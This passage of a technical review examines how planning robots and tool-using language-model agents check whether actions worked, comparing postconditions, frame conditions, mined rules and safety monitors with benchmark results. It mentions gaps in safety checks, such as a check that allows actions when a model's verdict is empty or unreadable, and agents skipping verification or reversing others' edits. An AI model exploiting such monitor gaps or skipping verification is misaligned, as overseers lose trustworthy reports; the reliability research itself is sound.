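RVPLAN's monitors check only preconditions. Ferrando and Cardoso reason that the effects of one action are mostly preconditions of the next, and that checking effects would also require a time limit for each effect to appear. But in their own example, the rover's five-action plan includes two tank inspections, and no later action requires a tank to have been inspected. The monitor would therefore not detect the failure of both inspections, although inspecting the tanks is the purpose of the plan. PLANEX would detect it, because its last kernel contains the goal.

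Borrajo and Veloso (2024), in *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis*, also look for changes that make a plan shorter. They record causal links, each consisting of an action, a fact it produces and a later action that needs that fact. In their example, a robot must collect object O1 from room L1 and O2 from room L2. For each object, it must move to the room, prepare the object and grasp it, so the plan has six actions.

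Suppose another agent hands O2 to the robot just after the robot reaches L1. The robot no longer needs to grasp O2, so the program deletes that action. It also deletes preparing O2, which served only that grasp, and moving to L2, which served only those two actions. The robot then only has to prepare and grasp O1. PLANEX would have had to replan, because every kernel before the last requires O2 to be in L2, and the last requires the robot to be holding both objects.

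The links also provide part of the answer to Wilkins's question about what is worth checking. In this example they contain six facts, and the robot can ignore changes to other facts when it looks for shortcuts.

Borrajo and Veloso compared their method with replanning after every unexpected change, in simulated tasks of collecting objects, questioning people and cooking. Replanning took up to about a hundred times as much computation but usually found slightly shorter plans. In one object-collecting task, the robot needed 33 actions with replanning and 41 with their method. The set-up favoured their method because the robot saw five new objects, people or ingredients after every action, and each change triggered replanning.

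In *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution*, Borrajo, Canonaco and colleagues (2025) applied planning and monitoring to office work such as reading data files, making slides and sending emails. A language model translates the user's request into a starting state and goals, and a conventional planner finds the steps. Each action has a function that carries it out and a success function that returns true or false. If the success function returns false, GenPlanX makes a new plan.

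A success function may check very little. The one for reading a data file tests only whether the stored result is a table of data, so an empty table or last year's figures would pass. Checking a value that the action itself has just stored is reasonable for reading a file, because that value is the action's only effect. A success function for a refund would need to query the order instead.

GenPlanX does not translate its observations back into the facts the planner uses. It can therefore detect that an action failed its own test, but it has no equivalent of a kernel to check whether the remaining steps are still valid.

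### Current robots

*Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (Wertheim and Brafman, 2025) describes a common design in today's planning systems, in which the robot updates its record of the world after each action and replans if an observation is unexpected. The planner usually assumes that it knows the current state and that each action has one definite outcome. These assumptions keep planning fast but give the robot no reason to seek information, so it may drive to a door without first checking whether it is open, much as Shakey did. Probabilistic planners can account for the value of looking first, but they have difficulty with large numbers of objects and possible observations.

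Many newer robots do not use declared facts. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. According to *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026), these models cannot consistently track progress through a long task, adjust to changes or recover from failures. Some developers therefore use a general AI model to check the results. After pulling on a drawer, for instance, the robot takes a new image, and the model decides whether to reach inside or pull again. PLANEX made the same kind of choice by testing a written list of facts, but this model has to interpret the image and determine what the next step needs without such a list.

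Other systems compare possible outcomes before they act. One, τ0-WM, predicts what the camera would see after different movements and scores each prediction by how much progress it shows on the task. After moving, the robot still needs a new image to check whether the prediction was right.

Robots that observe the results of their actions are still unreliable. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, which adjusts its movements in response to what it sees, completed 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark. DM0.5, the best of the specially trained robot models listed, completed 19.34%. These scores combine perception, planning and movement, so they do not show how many failures began with a robot not noticing that an action hadn't worked. For example, a robot may see that a drawer is still shut but be unable to open it.

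## What must a declared effect say, and what can a check look at?

A check on a software agent can examine the tool's reply, the agent's own record of the world, or the world itself. After the refund on order 1007, they might look like this:

| What the check examines | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The reply | the refund tool returns "succeeded, 40.00" | a reply that does not match the order |
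| The agent's record | the agent's stored notes give a refunded total of 40.00 | a wrong reply copied into the notes, or a later change to the order |
| The world | a new query to the order returns a refunded total of 40.00 | any effect that the query does not cover |

Checking the refund tool's reply takes the least work because the reply arrives anyway. Reading the order takes another call, and somebody has to know which query to make. That query's result is also a tool's reply, so it can be wrong too. But it comes from a separate request made after the action, so a fault in the refund tool alone will not corrupt it.

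### ToolGate's trusted record

*ToolGate* checks replies to protect the agent's record, which it calls the trusted state. The record is a set of entries, each with a name, a value and a type. It starts with facts from the user's request, such as a location, and after that only a reply that passes its check can change it.

Each tool has a precondition P, which tests the record S, and a postcondition Q, which tests the record together with the reply r. ToolGate considers only tools whose preconditions are true. After the call it applies this rule:

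```
accept = 1   if Q(S, r) is true and r is well formed
accept = 0   otherwise

new S = Update(S, r)   if accept = 1
new S = S              if accept = 0
```

A reply is "well formed" if it has the right structure and format. Each tool has a fixed Update function that writes the accepted reply into the record.

In one worked example, a user asks about today's weather in New York. The first tool returns the status "success" and reports 72 degrees and sunny. The postcondition also requires the humidity, which is missing, so ToolGate discards the reply without changing the record, marks the tool as failed and calls a second weather tool. The second reply includes the humidity, so it passes and goes into the record.

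Most people asking about the weather would have been happy with the first reply, so this postcondition is stricter than the task requires. In another example, the postcondition is too loose. It requires a search for tutorial videos to return a list in which every video has a title and a web address. An empty list passes because it contains no video that lacks a title or address. A list of cooking videos would also pass.

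The ToolGate team tested the system on ToolBench, a benchmark with more than 16,000 web services, and on three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, which connects agents to live services. They also switched off parts of the checking. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| Version | ToolBench, three task groups | MCP-Universe, average |
|---|---|---|
| Full ToolGate | 85.5%, 93.0%, 91.8% | 57.0% |
| No precondition check | 81.2%, 89.2%, 86.4% | 52.5% |
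| No postcondition check | 75.5%, 82.8%, 79.2% | 46.2% |
| Neither check | 69.2%, 74.5%, 62.5% | 37.6% |
| ToolChain*, the strongest competitor | 82.8%, 90.5%, 88.5% | 51.5% |

Removing ToolGate's postcondition check lowered its score on MCP-Universe by 10.8 points, while removing the precondition check lowered it by 4.5. With DeepSeek V3.2, the drops were 7.1 and 3.5 points. The three MCP-Universe groups contain only 118 tasks, so 10.8 points is about 13 tasks. ToolGate's lead over ToolChain* is less certain because it amounts to two tasks in the software repository group and two in the finance group.

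This is good evidence that checking replies helps, but part of the gain comes from retries. When the check rejects a reply, the system tries another tool, so the full version gets second attempts that the version without the check does not. Many of the tasks, such as planning a route, mainly involve looking things up, so a second attempt does little harm.

On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran and another 11.8% afterwards. More than half of the later rejections (6.3% of all calls) were for empty replies that came with a success code. An empty reply is often a silent failure, but it can also be correct. For example, a search for earlier refunds on order 1007 should return nothing if there were none, so a rule against empty replies would raise a false alarm. *ToolGate* does not report how many of its rejections were false alarms.

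### Discarding a reply does not undo the action

Rejecting a bad reply keeps it out of the record but does not undo what the tool did. Suppose a refund tool pays out 40.00 but its reply lacks a required confirmation number. Under ToolGate's rule, the system discards the reply, so the record still shows a refunded total of 0.00 and the precondition for a refund still holds. If the system then issues the refund through a second tool, the customer receives 80.00 in total.

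The agent's record can also differ from the world because someone else has changed something. ToolGate's formal example is a tool that lists the files in a directory. Its postcondition requires the reply to equal the listing already in the record. If a colleague has added a file since that listing was recorded, the correct reply fails the check.

A check can also accept a wrong result. Kraishan's corrupted values had the right type, so a check on structure and format would accept them, and a wrong balance would enter the trusted record.

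*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses postconditions that relate a tool's inputs to its outputs. For instance, a payment tool must receive a positive amount and a valid payment method, and must return a confirmation number. Such a contract can compare the amount in the reply with the amount in the request. It would catch a reply of 0.40 to a refund request for 40.00, but would miss the error if the service refunded 0.40 and reported 40.00.

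Soteria relies on these postconditions before any tool runs. A language model writes a plan with branches, such as one that cancels an airline reservation only if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours. An automated program verifier then tries to prove that no path through the plan breaks a rule. The proof assumes that every tool satisfies its postcondition.

During the run, a monitor tests that assumption on each reply. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status is not "cancelled", Soteria stops the whole run, because the proof depended on a description of the tool that turned out to be false. ToolGate would try another tool instead. Stopping is better for a refund, where another attempt may pay the customer twice, but stopping can leave a task half finished.

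Soteria had no rule violations in 207 tasks with each of four models. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best competing method. But He and colleagues counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also did not test the postcondition check on its own, so the results mainly support planning ahead and blocking bad calls.

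One of Soteria's rules does go beyond the reply by requiring the agent, in file tasks, to read each file back after writing it. Without this rule, Gemini 3 Flash finished one task in two calls, looking up a list of experiments and writing the best one to a file that it never read back. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this read, and checks again when the task ends. Something still has to compare the contents of the file with what the agent meant to write.

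### Reading the world

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) pairs each action with a verifier that can query the database or service directly. If the state is unstructured, such as the text of a web page, a language model can interpret it. The verifier returns true, false or unknown. It is only allowed to read state, so running it again is safe.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, a related method that reads a tool's current state before a call. Its rules can refer to that state as well as to the history of calls. Small functions fetch the state, and Agent-C runs the ones the proposed call needs. A postcondition check could also use a function that returns the refunded total, running it once before the refund and once after.

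Direct access does not settle what to compare. The same paper on verified tool calls warns that an incomplete verifier may accept a partial success as a complete one. The refund shows how easily this happens. Here are four possible postconditions, each tested on a correct refund and three faulty ones:

| What happened | A refund record exists | Refunded total is at least 40.00 | Refunded total is the old total plus 40.00 | Old total plus 40.00, and no other order changed |
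|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.00 refunded once | true | true | true | true |
| 0.40 refunded | true | false | false | false |
| 40.00 refunded twice | true | true | false | false |
| 40.00 refunded once, but order 1008 also changed | true | true | true | false |

The check "a refund record exists" passes even when the amount is wrong. Requiring a total of at least 40.00 catches that error but passes when a duplicate brings the total to 80.00. If the shop had already refunded 40.00 last month, both checks would pass even if the new refund did nothing. Requiring the new total to equal the old total plus 40.00 catches the wrong amount, the duplicate and the missing refund. Only the check in the last column, which adds a frame condition, catches the change to order 1008.

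A postcondition is partial if a wrong outcome can satisfy it, and complete otherwise. Even the last column is partial, since the shop might have sent two emails.

A partial postcondition is still useful. If it states something that every correct refund must satisfy, a verdict of false means that something went wrong, but a verdict of true rules out only the errors the postcondition covers. It makes sense to cover the most expensive errors first, which for a refund are paying the wrong amount and paying twice.

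### Frame conditions

*StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to update Alice's address. If the agent does this but also changes Bob's address, a check on Alice's record alone will still pass.

StateForge, which creates practice tasks for training agents, checks an agent's work by comparing the entire state before and after. It first runs a sequence of calls that completes the task and stores the resulting additions, deletions and modifications. An agent in training then starts from its own copy of the same initial state, and passes only if its final state differs from the initial one by exactly those changes. It doesn't matter which calls the agent makes or in what order.

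For one stage of training StateForge also uses a graded score:

```
score = m / (n + u)
```

Here n is the number of required changes, m is how many of them the agent made correctly, and u is the size of the unwanted changes. Suppose a refund requires three changes and the agent makes all of them correctly. If it also resets one status field, the score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If it instead deletes another order with 12 fields, the score is 3 / (3 + 12) = 0.2. A check on a live refund should return false in both cases, but in training the score lets the agent learn from an almost correct attempt.

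"No other changes" is much harder to write for a real shop. A correct refund also updates the order's last-changed time, adds a line to the accounts and lowers the day's sales. A literal frame condition would be false for every correct refund, so its author has to find and allow these side effects. The new refund record also has a number and a time that nobody can predict. StateForge has rules that adjust such generated values before it compares them.

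The verifier also has to read everything the frame condition covers. StateForge can do this because its environments are simulated, so it can take a complete snapshot of each. A shop's data may be spread over its own database, a payment company, a mail system and a warehouse, so copying all of it before every refund is impractical. The usual compromise is to compare only a few things that a faulty refund might damage, such as the customer's other orders.

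A comparison of the whole database would also count other people's changes against the agent. Customers may place orders and colleagues may edit them while the agent issues a refund. StateForge avoids this by giving each agent its own copy of the database. In some of its tasks, the training program deliberately overwrites work the agent has finished, and the agent passes only if it repairs the damage. On a live system, an agent that had learned to remove every unexpected difference might reverse a colleague's legitimate edit.

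Even the clause about the total can fail for this reason. If a colleague refunds 10.00 on order 1007 in the same minute, the total rises from 0.00 to 50.00 instead of 40.00, and the check raises a false alarm. A safer clause would require exactly one new refund record for 40.00 with the agent's request number. Similarly, if the shop's systems log which request made each change, the verifier can apply the frame condition only to the agent's changes.

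Where no such log exists, a developer can at least declare which data a tool may touch. StateForge's tools have declared write scopes, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) uses a similar declaration with three parts:

- The type of effect: the tool only computes, only reads, makes a change that someone can correct later, or makes a change that nobody can take back.
- Whether a second identical call leaves the same state as one call.
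- A footprint, which is a pattern that describes the data the call may touch.

The declaration takes little work, and *Contract2Tool* explores whether a system could learn such contracts from evidence about the tools (*Contract2Tool*, 2026). A footprint for the refund tool might include the order and its refund records, so the verifier can treat a change by the tool to any other order as an error. The rest of the postcondition is still needed, because a refund of the wrong amount, such as 0.40, can change only records inside the footprint.

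Comparing two snapshots also misses any change that is undone before the second one is taken. If the refund tool marks the order as unshipped and then restores its status, the snapshots match, but the warehouse may already have sent the goods again.

### Effects that last only a moment

Desktop programs often confirm an action with a message that vanishes after a few seconds, so a verifier that checks too late will miss it. The verifier in *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) can use an extra screenshot to catch such messages.

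TutorialGUI turns software tutorials into reusable procedures for agents, and each one declares its expected effects. After the agent tries a procedure in the real program, a vision model compares a screenshot from before the attempt with one taken once the screen has settled. The model may also receive a screenshot taken immediately after the action. If the declared effect is a message and this screenshot clearly shows it, the effect passes even if the message has disappeared by the time the screen settles.

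The vision model marks each effect as pass, fail or inconclusive, and the overall verdict is "verified" only if all of them pass. The model is instructed to disregard the agent's claims of completion and, for questions about files, to prefer a direct reading of the file to the screenshots. This preference is sensible because a "file saved" message, like a tool's reply, is only the program's own report.

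Fu and colleagues tested whether verdicts stayed the same when the inputs changed, for example when a procedure for plotting ln(x) had to plot sin(2x). They ran 349 procedures with four new inputs each, and the verdict matched the original in 97.71% of the 1,396 runs. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, because wrongly accepting both runs would also count as a match. The same model, Qwen3.8-Max, planned the actions and judged the results, so it could have made the same mistake in both roles.

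A screenshot is also useful because a click can reach its target without having the intended effect. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang, Chia and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a click reached its target from whether it worked. The paper's agent operates desktop programs with a mouse and keyboard and runs on a framework called openJiuwen. When the agent names a window for a click, the framework tries to bring that window to the front. If it cannot, it sends no click and returns a failure mark.

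If the click goes through, the reply contains a success mark, which means only that the click reached the stated position in the stated window. A click on "Cancel" would get the same mark as a click on "Save", so the reply also includes a screenshot of the window, taken 0.8 seconds later, from which the model judges the effect. A fixed delay won't suit every effect, since a brief message may already have disappeared and a slow export may still be running. For saved documents, the agent can read the file from disk, including details such as fonts and cell values.

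The openJiuwen team removed the marks, the pictures and the failure replies in 49 tasks that used a word processor or an image editor. The score fell from 49 to 47, but the team did not trace either loss to a missing check, and a difference that small could be due to chance. The effect on cost was clearer in the image editor, where the agent asked to see the screen 195 times instead of 61 and the estimated cost rose by 57%. The model still checked its work, but each look now took a separate step. Both versions could read saved files, so the experiment does not measure the value of reading them.

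In one of the two lost tasks, the user wanted uppercase text changed to lowercase. The agent changed only the stretches that were all in capitals, then read the saved file and confirmed the change. The correct answer had every letter in lowercase, so the agent had read the file accurately but checked it against the wrong expectation.

### Effects that are due later

A check made straight after a refund cannot settle whether the shop will send a confirmation. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, treat such an effect as a pending obligation. Their system, ContrAgent, follows an agent's tool calls and compares them with rules about order, amounts and required follow-ups. A rule that every refund must eventually lead to a confirmation works like this:

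| Point in the session | State of the rule |
|---|---|
| No refund yet | satisfied so far |
| Agent issues the refund | confirmation pending |
| Agent sends the confirmation | satisfied so far |
| Session ends with the confirmation sent | satisfied |
| Session ends without it | failed |

The rule is only "satisfied so far" until the end because another refund would create another obligation. ContrAgent labels each of the first three stages "active", so a program can't conclude from that label that the confirmation has gone out.

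ContrAgent treats the end of the session as the deadline for anything the agent must "eventually" do. When the agent reaches that point, ContrAgent sends it a list of pending obligations with a request to carry them out. A developer can also write a stricter rule that requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action, and ContrAgent then rejects any other call.

ContrAgent was tested on rules about calls. A typical rule limits refunds to $42, so ContrAgent blocks a proposed $50 refund before it runs. In 280 simulated customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the share of forbidden requests correctly blocked from 32% to 98%, while the completion rate for permitted requests fell only slightly, from 91% to 90%. The experiment did not measure whether permitted actions had their intended effects.

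ContrAgent has access to the calls, the replies and the model's messages, but it does not query the shop's mail log. If the rule counts a call to the mail tool as a confirmation, that call fulfils the obligation even if no email arrives. For another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues included 37 rules that ContrAgent could check from the names, inputs and order of the calls, and left out rules that needed facts from the database. ContrAgent can withhold a reply that breaks a rule, but, like ToolGate, it cannot reverse what the tool has already done.

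The end of the session is also too early a deadline for some effects. If the 40.00 takes three days to reach the customer's bank account, the agent will have finished by then. The shop needs a separate process that records the pending check and runs it when the payment is due. Until that check runs, the shop's database may show the refund as complete, but the verdict on the payment is unknown.

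## Who writes the postconditions, and how good are they?

A person can write a postcondition, a program can derive one from records of past runs, or a language model can draft one from the user's request or a tool's documentation. People tend to leave requirements out, rules derived from past runs tend to repeat whatever usually happened, and a model's draft can be too vague to catch a wrong amount.

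### Checks written by people

In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) asked 24 programmers to write checks for an aerospace program. Each programmer first worked from the written requirements alone, then added checks to an existing program meant to meet those requirements. The team compared these checks with voting, in which several independently written programs do the same calculation and the majority answer is used.

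The programmers differed greatly in their ability to write checks that caught errors. Some checks could have caught an error but were in the wrong place, and many reported errors that did not exist. Checks based only on the requirements were generally less effective than those checks combined with others written after reading the code. But the checks also found faults that voting among 28 versions of the program had missed when tested on a million random inputs. A check can examine a value in the middle of a calculation, whereas voting compares only the final answers.

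A developer who knows the shop's refund policy but not the payment service may not think to test whether the refund amount is in cents.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, published in October 2026, measured how complete the checks in current agent programs are. It covers 496 places in 40 popular open-source programs where the program calls a model and acts on the output. The postconditions in this study restrict which outputs the program accepts. For example, a program may require the model to choose an available tool. These checks run before the action, so they don't test its effects.

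Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which ones are missing. The researchers therefore had language models write two contracts for each call. One model described the call's purpose, and another wrote the expected contract from that description without seeing the code. A third extracted the contract the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two contracts. Human reviewers then made 17,428 judgements on the models' work.

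A requirement had to pass three tests to enter the expected contract. They work equally well for a refund:

- Some failure must get through without it. "The refunded total rises by exactly 40.00" passes this test because it stops a refund of 0.40.
- It must not reject a legitimate result. "The refund record appears within one second" fails because a correct refund may be slower.
- The other requirements must not already imply it. "The refunded total has changed" adds nothing to a clause that gives the exact amount.

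The programs had plenty of checks but met few of their expected contracts in full:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Calls with code checks both before and after | 82% |
| Expected requirements not fully met | 63% |
| Expected postconditions not fully met | 72% |
| Calls that met their whole expected contract | 5.3% |

Many programs checked the form of an output but not its meaning. STORM, a research assistant, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects it only if the answer starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal counts as approval. Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has an optional safety check that likewise allows an action if the model's verdict is empty, is unreadable or never arrives.

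The 63% figure depends on the researchers' view of what each call needs, and it overstates the danger, because they judged only 17% of the gaps to be technically exploitable. Still, 38 separate weaknesses let a harmful output through in tests. Adding the missing requirement in code stopped the original problem in all 38 cases, and in 23 of them there was no known way around the fix. The fixes ranged from 1 to 366 lines, so some missing checks take little code to add once somebody has noticed them.

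### Rules learned from past runs

Mining rules from past runs avoids the need to think of every requirement in advance. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed for ordinary programs, works in four steps:

1. Record the values of variables at chosen points, such as the start and end of each routine.
2. Propose every property that fits a list of templates, such as "x is positive" or "x equals y".
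3. Discard each property that any record violates.
4. Discard properties that could easily have survived by chance.

Suppose a shop's log contains three refunds:

| Total before | Amount | Total after | Emails sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 | 1 |
| 10.00 | 30.00 | 40.00 | 1 |
| 0.00 | 60.00 | 60.00 | 1 |

The first and third refunds fit the property "total after = amount", but the second violates it, so the property is discarded. "Total after = total before + amount" and "one email sent" fit all three refunds, and both belong in the postcondition. "The amount is at most 60.00" also fits all three, but only because the log happens to contain no larger refund.

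The fourth step removes some accidents. Take a whole number that ranges from −10 to 10 and is never 0 in the records. If all 21 values were equally likely, the chance of s records all missing 0 would be:

```
(1 - 1/21)^s
```

If all values are equally likely, the probability that 0 is absent by chance is about 61% for 10 records, so its absence means little. For 100 records the probability is about 0.8%, which makes the property "x is not 0" more believable. But real values are rarely equally likely, and no number of past refunds can establish that the next one won't be larger.

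Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, applied this idea to agents' tools. They mined rules from 400 fault-free task runs in ToolMaze, a benchmark that tests how agents cope with faulty tools. For each tool, the program learned which fields a reply contains and what type of value each field holds. It also looked for five kinds of relation:

| Rule | Evidence needed to accept it | Example for a refund tool |
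|---|---|---|
| Echo | a field equals the matching input in every run, with at least 2 examples | the order number in the reply is the one in the request |
| Positive value | at least 3 numbers, all above 0 | the refunded amount is above 0 |
| Known category | at least 4 examples with no more than 8 different values, in a field with a name like "status" | the status is "pending" or "succeeded" |
| Linear relation | at least 4 examples with 3 different values, all fitting g = a × f + b | the total charge is the price plus a fixed fee |
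| Date order | at least 2 examples, all in the same order | the start date is not after the end date |

The program accepted 15,041 of 15,551 candidate rules. Building the set took less than two seconds and needed no calls to a language model. But the thresholds for accepting a rule are low. If an account balance happened to be positive in three runs, the program would produce a rule that balances are always positive, and the first overdrawn account would trigger a false alarm.

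The monitor checks each tool's reply against the rules for that tool. If the reply breaks a rule, the monitor passes the reply to the agent unchanged but attaches an alarm. The alarm names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could try next, including the same tool again, but the agent can ignore it. In one example, a weather tool returned the temperature as text instead of a whole number, and the alarm listed a second weather tool.

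Like ToolGate, the monitor checks only the reply and doesn't query the world.

### How many alarms are true?

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the rules on tasks they had not used to mine them. The monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct replies. An earlier version that relied only on the declared form of the replies flagged 55% of faults and 18% of correct replies.

A false-alarm rate of 1.39% looks small, but most replies are correct, so there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a true one. Suppose 1% of replies are faulty. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are faulty and 9,900 are correct:

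```
true alarms  = 100   × 0.796  = 79.6
false alarms = 9,900 × 0.0139 = 137.6
share true   = 79.6 / (79.6 + 137.6) = 0.37
```

Only about 37% of alarms are true. The share depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Share of replies that are faulty | True alarms per 10,000 replies | False alarms per 10,000 replies | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 139 | 5% |
| 1% | 80 | 138 | 37% |
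| 10% | 796 | 125 | 86% |

With the earlier version of the monitor, only 3% of alarms would be true if 1% of replies were faulty.

An alarm is still informative, because it raises the chance of a fault from 1% to 37%. The absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.2%. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad it would be to act on a false alarm.

False alarms also add up over a long task. If each correct reply independently had a 1.39% chance of raising a false alarm, a task with 50 calls would have about a 50% chance of at least one. In a trial without faults, 14 of 114 runs had false alarms.

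The team also ran the same method on stored replies from 427 real public tools, and it flagged 0.80% of the replies held back for testing. Most alarms were for unexpected fields, which are often harmless. But some were caused by real problems, such as a flight service that returned the error "invalid ident" inside a response marked as successful. The team did not check every alarm, so the 0.80% is neither a fault rate nor a false-alarm rate.

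### Did the alarms help agents finish their tasks?

In the main trial, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max each attempted 80 ToolMaze tasks with and without the monitor. Every task had a silent fault in what the agent read from a tool.

With the monitor, the agents completed the task in 90 of 320 attempts, up from 35 without it. The monitor turned 62 failures into successes and 7 successes into failures. In a separate test with MiniMax M3, completed tasks rose similarly, from 5 to 20 out of 80. These gains are large, but agents with the monitor still failed most attempts.

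The alarms improved the two DeepSeek models' results by a similar amount when the models had a budget for extended reasoning. The models' instructions, with and without the monitor, also told them to consider whether each tool's output made sense. Extended reasoning and this general instruction therefore did not replace the alarms.

Further experiments showed that the list of alternative tools mattered more than the warning. The two DeepSeek models attempted 57 new tasks each under three conditions. Here the warnings appeared on every reply, whether or not the monitor had detected anything:

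| What the agent received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The ordinary replies | 29 of 114 |
| A general warning on every reply | 30 of 114 |
| The same warning and a list of alternative tools on every reply | 43 of 114 |

The warning alone made almost no difference, but adding the list raised completion by 11.4 points. None of the tools' descriptions named a substitute, so the list gave agents information they had lacked.

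Naming the broken rule did not clearly help either. In another experiment, agents completed 40 of 114 tasks when the alarm named the rule and 43 when it gave a general warning instead. Both alarms included the list of tools. These comparisons were too small to detect differences below about 18 points, so a precise description of the fault may still help.

These results make it harder to credit the mined rules with the jump from 35 to 90. In an earlier run of the 57 tasks, agents completed 33 of 114 when they received the warning and list only after a detected fault, and 46 when every reply included them. Panthi and Abdelfattah did not find a clear loss from using the detector, but they also did not show that detecting faults helps agents complete more tasks than simply telling them about the alternatives. The detector clearly reduces the number of warnings, from about 600 per model to between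 80 and 91.

The benefit also depends on whether the fault prevents the agent from finishing. The team ran 50 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with two kinds of fault. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the results were:

| Fault in the order details | Completed without the monitor | Completed with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible order status | 6 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
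| Payment that doesn't match the item total | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

In the second row, the monitor rescued nine tasks but caused nine others to fail, so the total did not change. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, agents completed 25 of 32 held-out tasks both with and without the monitor, although the monitor detected the fault every time. Most of those tasks could be finished despite the fault.

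Agents also gained nothing overall on fault-free tasks. They completed 74 of 114 both with and without the monitor; five tasks succeeded only with it and five only without it. At the average results, the monitor never does net harm, but at the pessimistic end of the statistical ranges, it helps only if at least 32% of tasks contain a fault. A team whose tools rarely fail would need to measure its own false alarms before relying on the gain.

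### Faults that the rules were not built for

The monitor's rules could express the retail and AppWorld faults, which favours the monitor. For a harder test, the team used the categories from Wu's study of silent failures in a personal assistant, and someone who had not seen the rules turned them into eight types of fault.

The monitor flagged 46.1% of the new faults with one DeepSeek model and 45.3% with the other. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers and categories, but only 6 of 27 (22%) that corrupted plausible text. Adding the results for both models gives a clearer picture of what it missed:

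| Fault | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Values moved into the wrong fields | 16 of 20 |
| An error page in place of the content | 6 of 20 |
| One reference number replaced by another | 2 of 18 |
| Text cut short | 0 of 16 |

A shortened customer complaint is still text, so it passes a rule that checks only types. If the missing part asks for a replacement instead of a refund, the agent may carry out the wrong request without triggering an alarm. To catch this, a rule would have to check the text's length or compare it with a second copy.

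A detection rate of 46% also makes the alarms less trustworthy. If 1% of replies are faulty and the false-alarm rate stays at 1.39%, only about 25% of alarms point to a faulty reply.

The monitor did not raise the number of completed tasks in this test, where agents already finished about two thirds of them. But completed tasks were not always correct. Without the monitor, corrupted values reached a later tool call or the final answer in about one in five of the runs where the team could trace them. About two thirds of these corrupted runs still passed the benchmark's test.

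### A usual result may be the wrong result

A mined rule describes what happened in the recorded runs, and those runs may contain the very mistake that the shop wants to catch. Suppose the payment service has always treated refund amounts as cents. Each reply contains the amount requested and the amount refunded:

| Requested | Refunded |
|---|---|
| 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 40.00 | 0.40 |
| 60.00 | 0.60 |
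| 80.00 | 0.80 |

These four replies are enough for the program to learn a linear rule:

```
refunded = 0.01 × requested
```

The rule fits the records perfectly, so a refund of 0.40 on order 1007 passes. If the payment company then fixes the fault and refunds 40.00, the monitor raises a false alarm. More records of the same mistake would only add support for the rule.

Panthi and Abdelfattah avoided this problem by mining runs to which the benchmark had added no faults. A shop that mines its live logs first needs a postcondition or a person to check which past refunds were correct.

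Logs can also lack rare but legitimate cases. If every recorded refund went to a card, the program may learn that "card" is the only valid payment method and flag the first refund to a gift voucher. Any change to the tool causes similar false alarms until someone mines the rules again.

Mined rules are more useful for finding the side effects that a frame condition should allow, such as a new line in the accounts. The refund amount should still come from the customer's request.

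### Postconditions drafted by a model

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) uses language models to turn a user's instruction into a plan with preconditions and postconditions. Its example instruction is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000."

The first model turns the instruction into a goal, with Alice as the recipient, 500 as the amount and 1000 as the threshold. A second model breaks the goal into steps that the available tools can carry out:

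| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Check the balance | none | the balance is known |
| Transfer $500 to Alice | the balance is known | the transfer is complete |

Both models write their output in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. A Prolog program checks that the output is well formed and prompts the model again if it isn't. During the task, the program compares each proposed action with the plan. If the agent tries to make the transfer first, the program blocks it and prompts the agent to check the balance.

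The example also shows how a model's draft can go wrong. The user allowed the transfer only if the balance was above $1000, but the precondition requires only that the balance is known, so a balance of $600 would satisfy it. The plan requires the user to confirm the transfer, so the user might notice the error, but the Prolog program can't detect it because the plan is well formed.

The postcondition is weak too. "The transfer is complete" gives no amount or recipient to compare with the bank's records, and RefineAct doesn't make that comparison anyway. After approving an action, it adds the postcondition to its list of established facts, so it can stop an agent from skipping a step but can't detect whether the step worked.

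RefineAct still made agents safer in 144 simulated tasks. The share of tasks with a safety violation fell from 77% to 39%, and the average helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The program sent 27% of proposed actions back for revision, and in 68% of these cases the agent then produced an acceptable action. It approved another 21% only if the user confirmed them, which may account for part of the improvement. The experiment used older OpenAI models, and another language model scored the results.

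Batole and colleagues did not measure how often the drafted plans misrepresented the user's instruction. The remaining 39% of violations can't be used as an estimate because some may come from correct plans that the agent failed to follow. Tasks with simple commands to block improved the most, while finance and smart-home tasks still had violations in 47% and 48% of cases. Batole and colleagues suggest the models may have missed some intermediate conditions in finance tasks.

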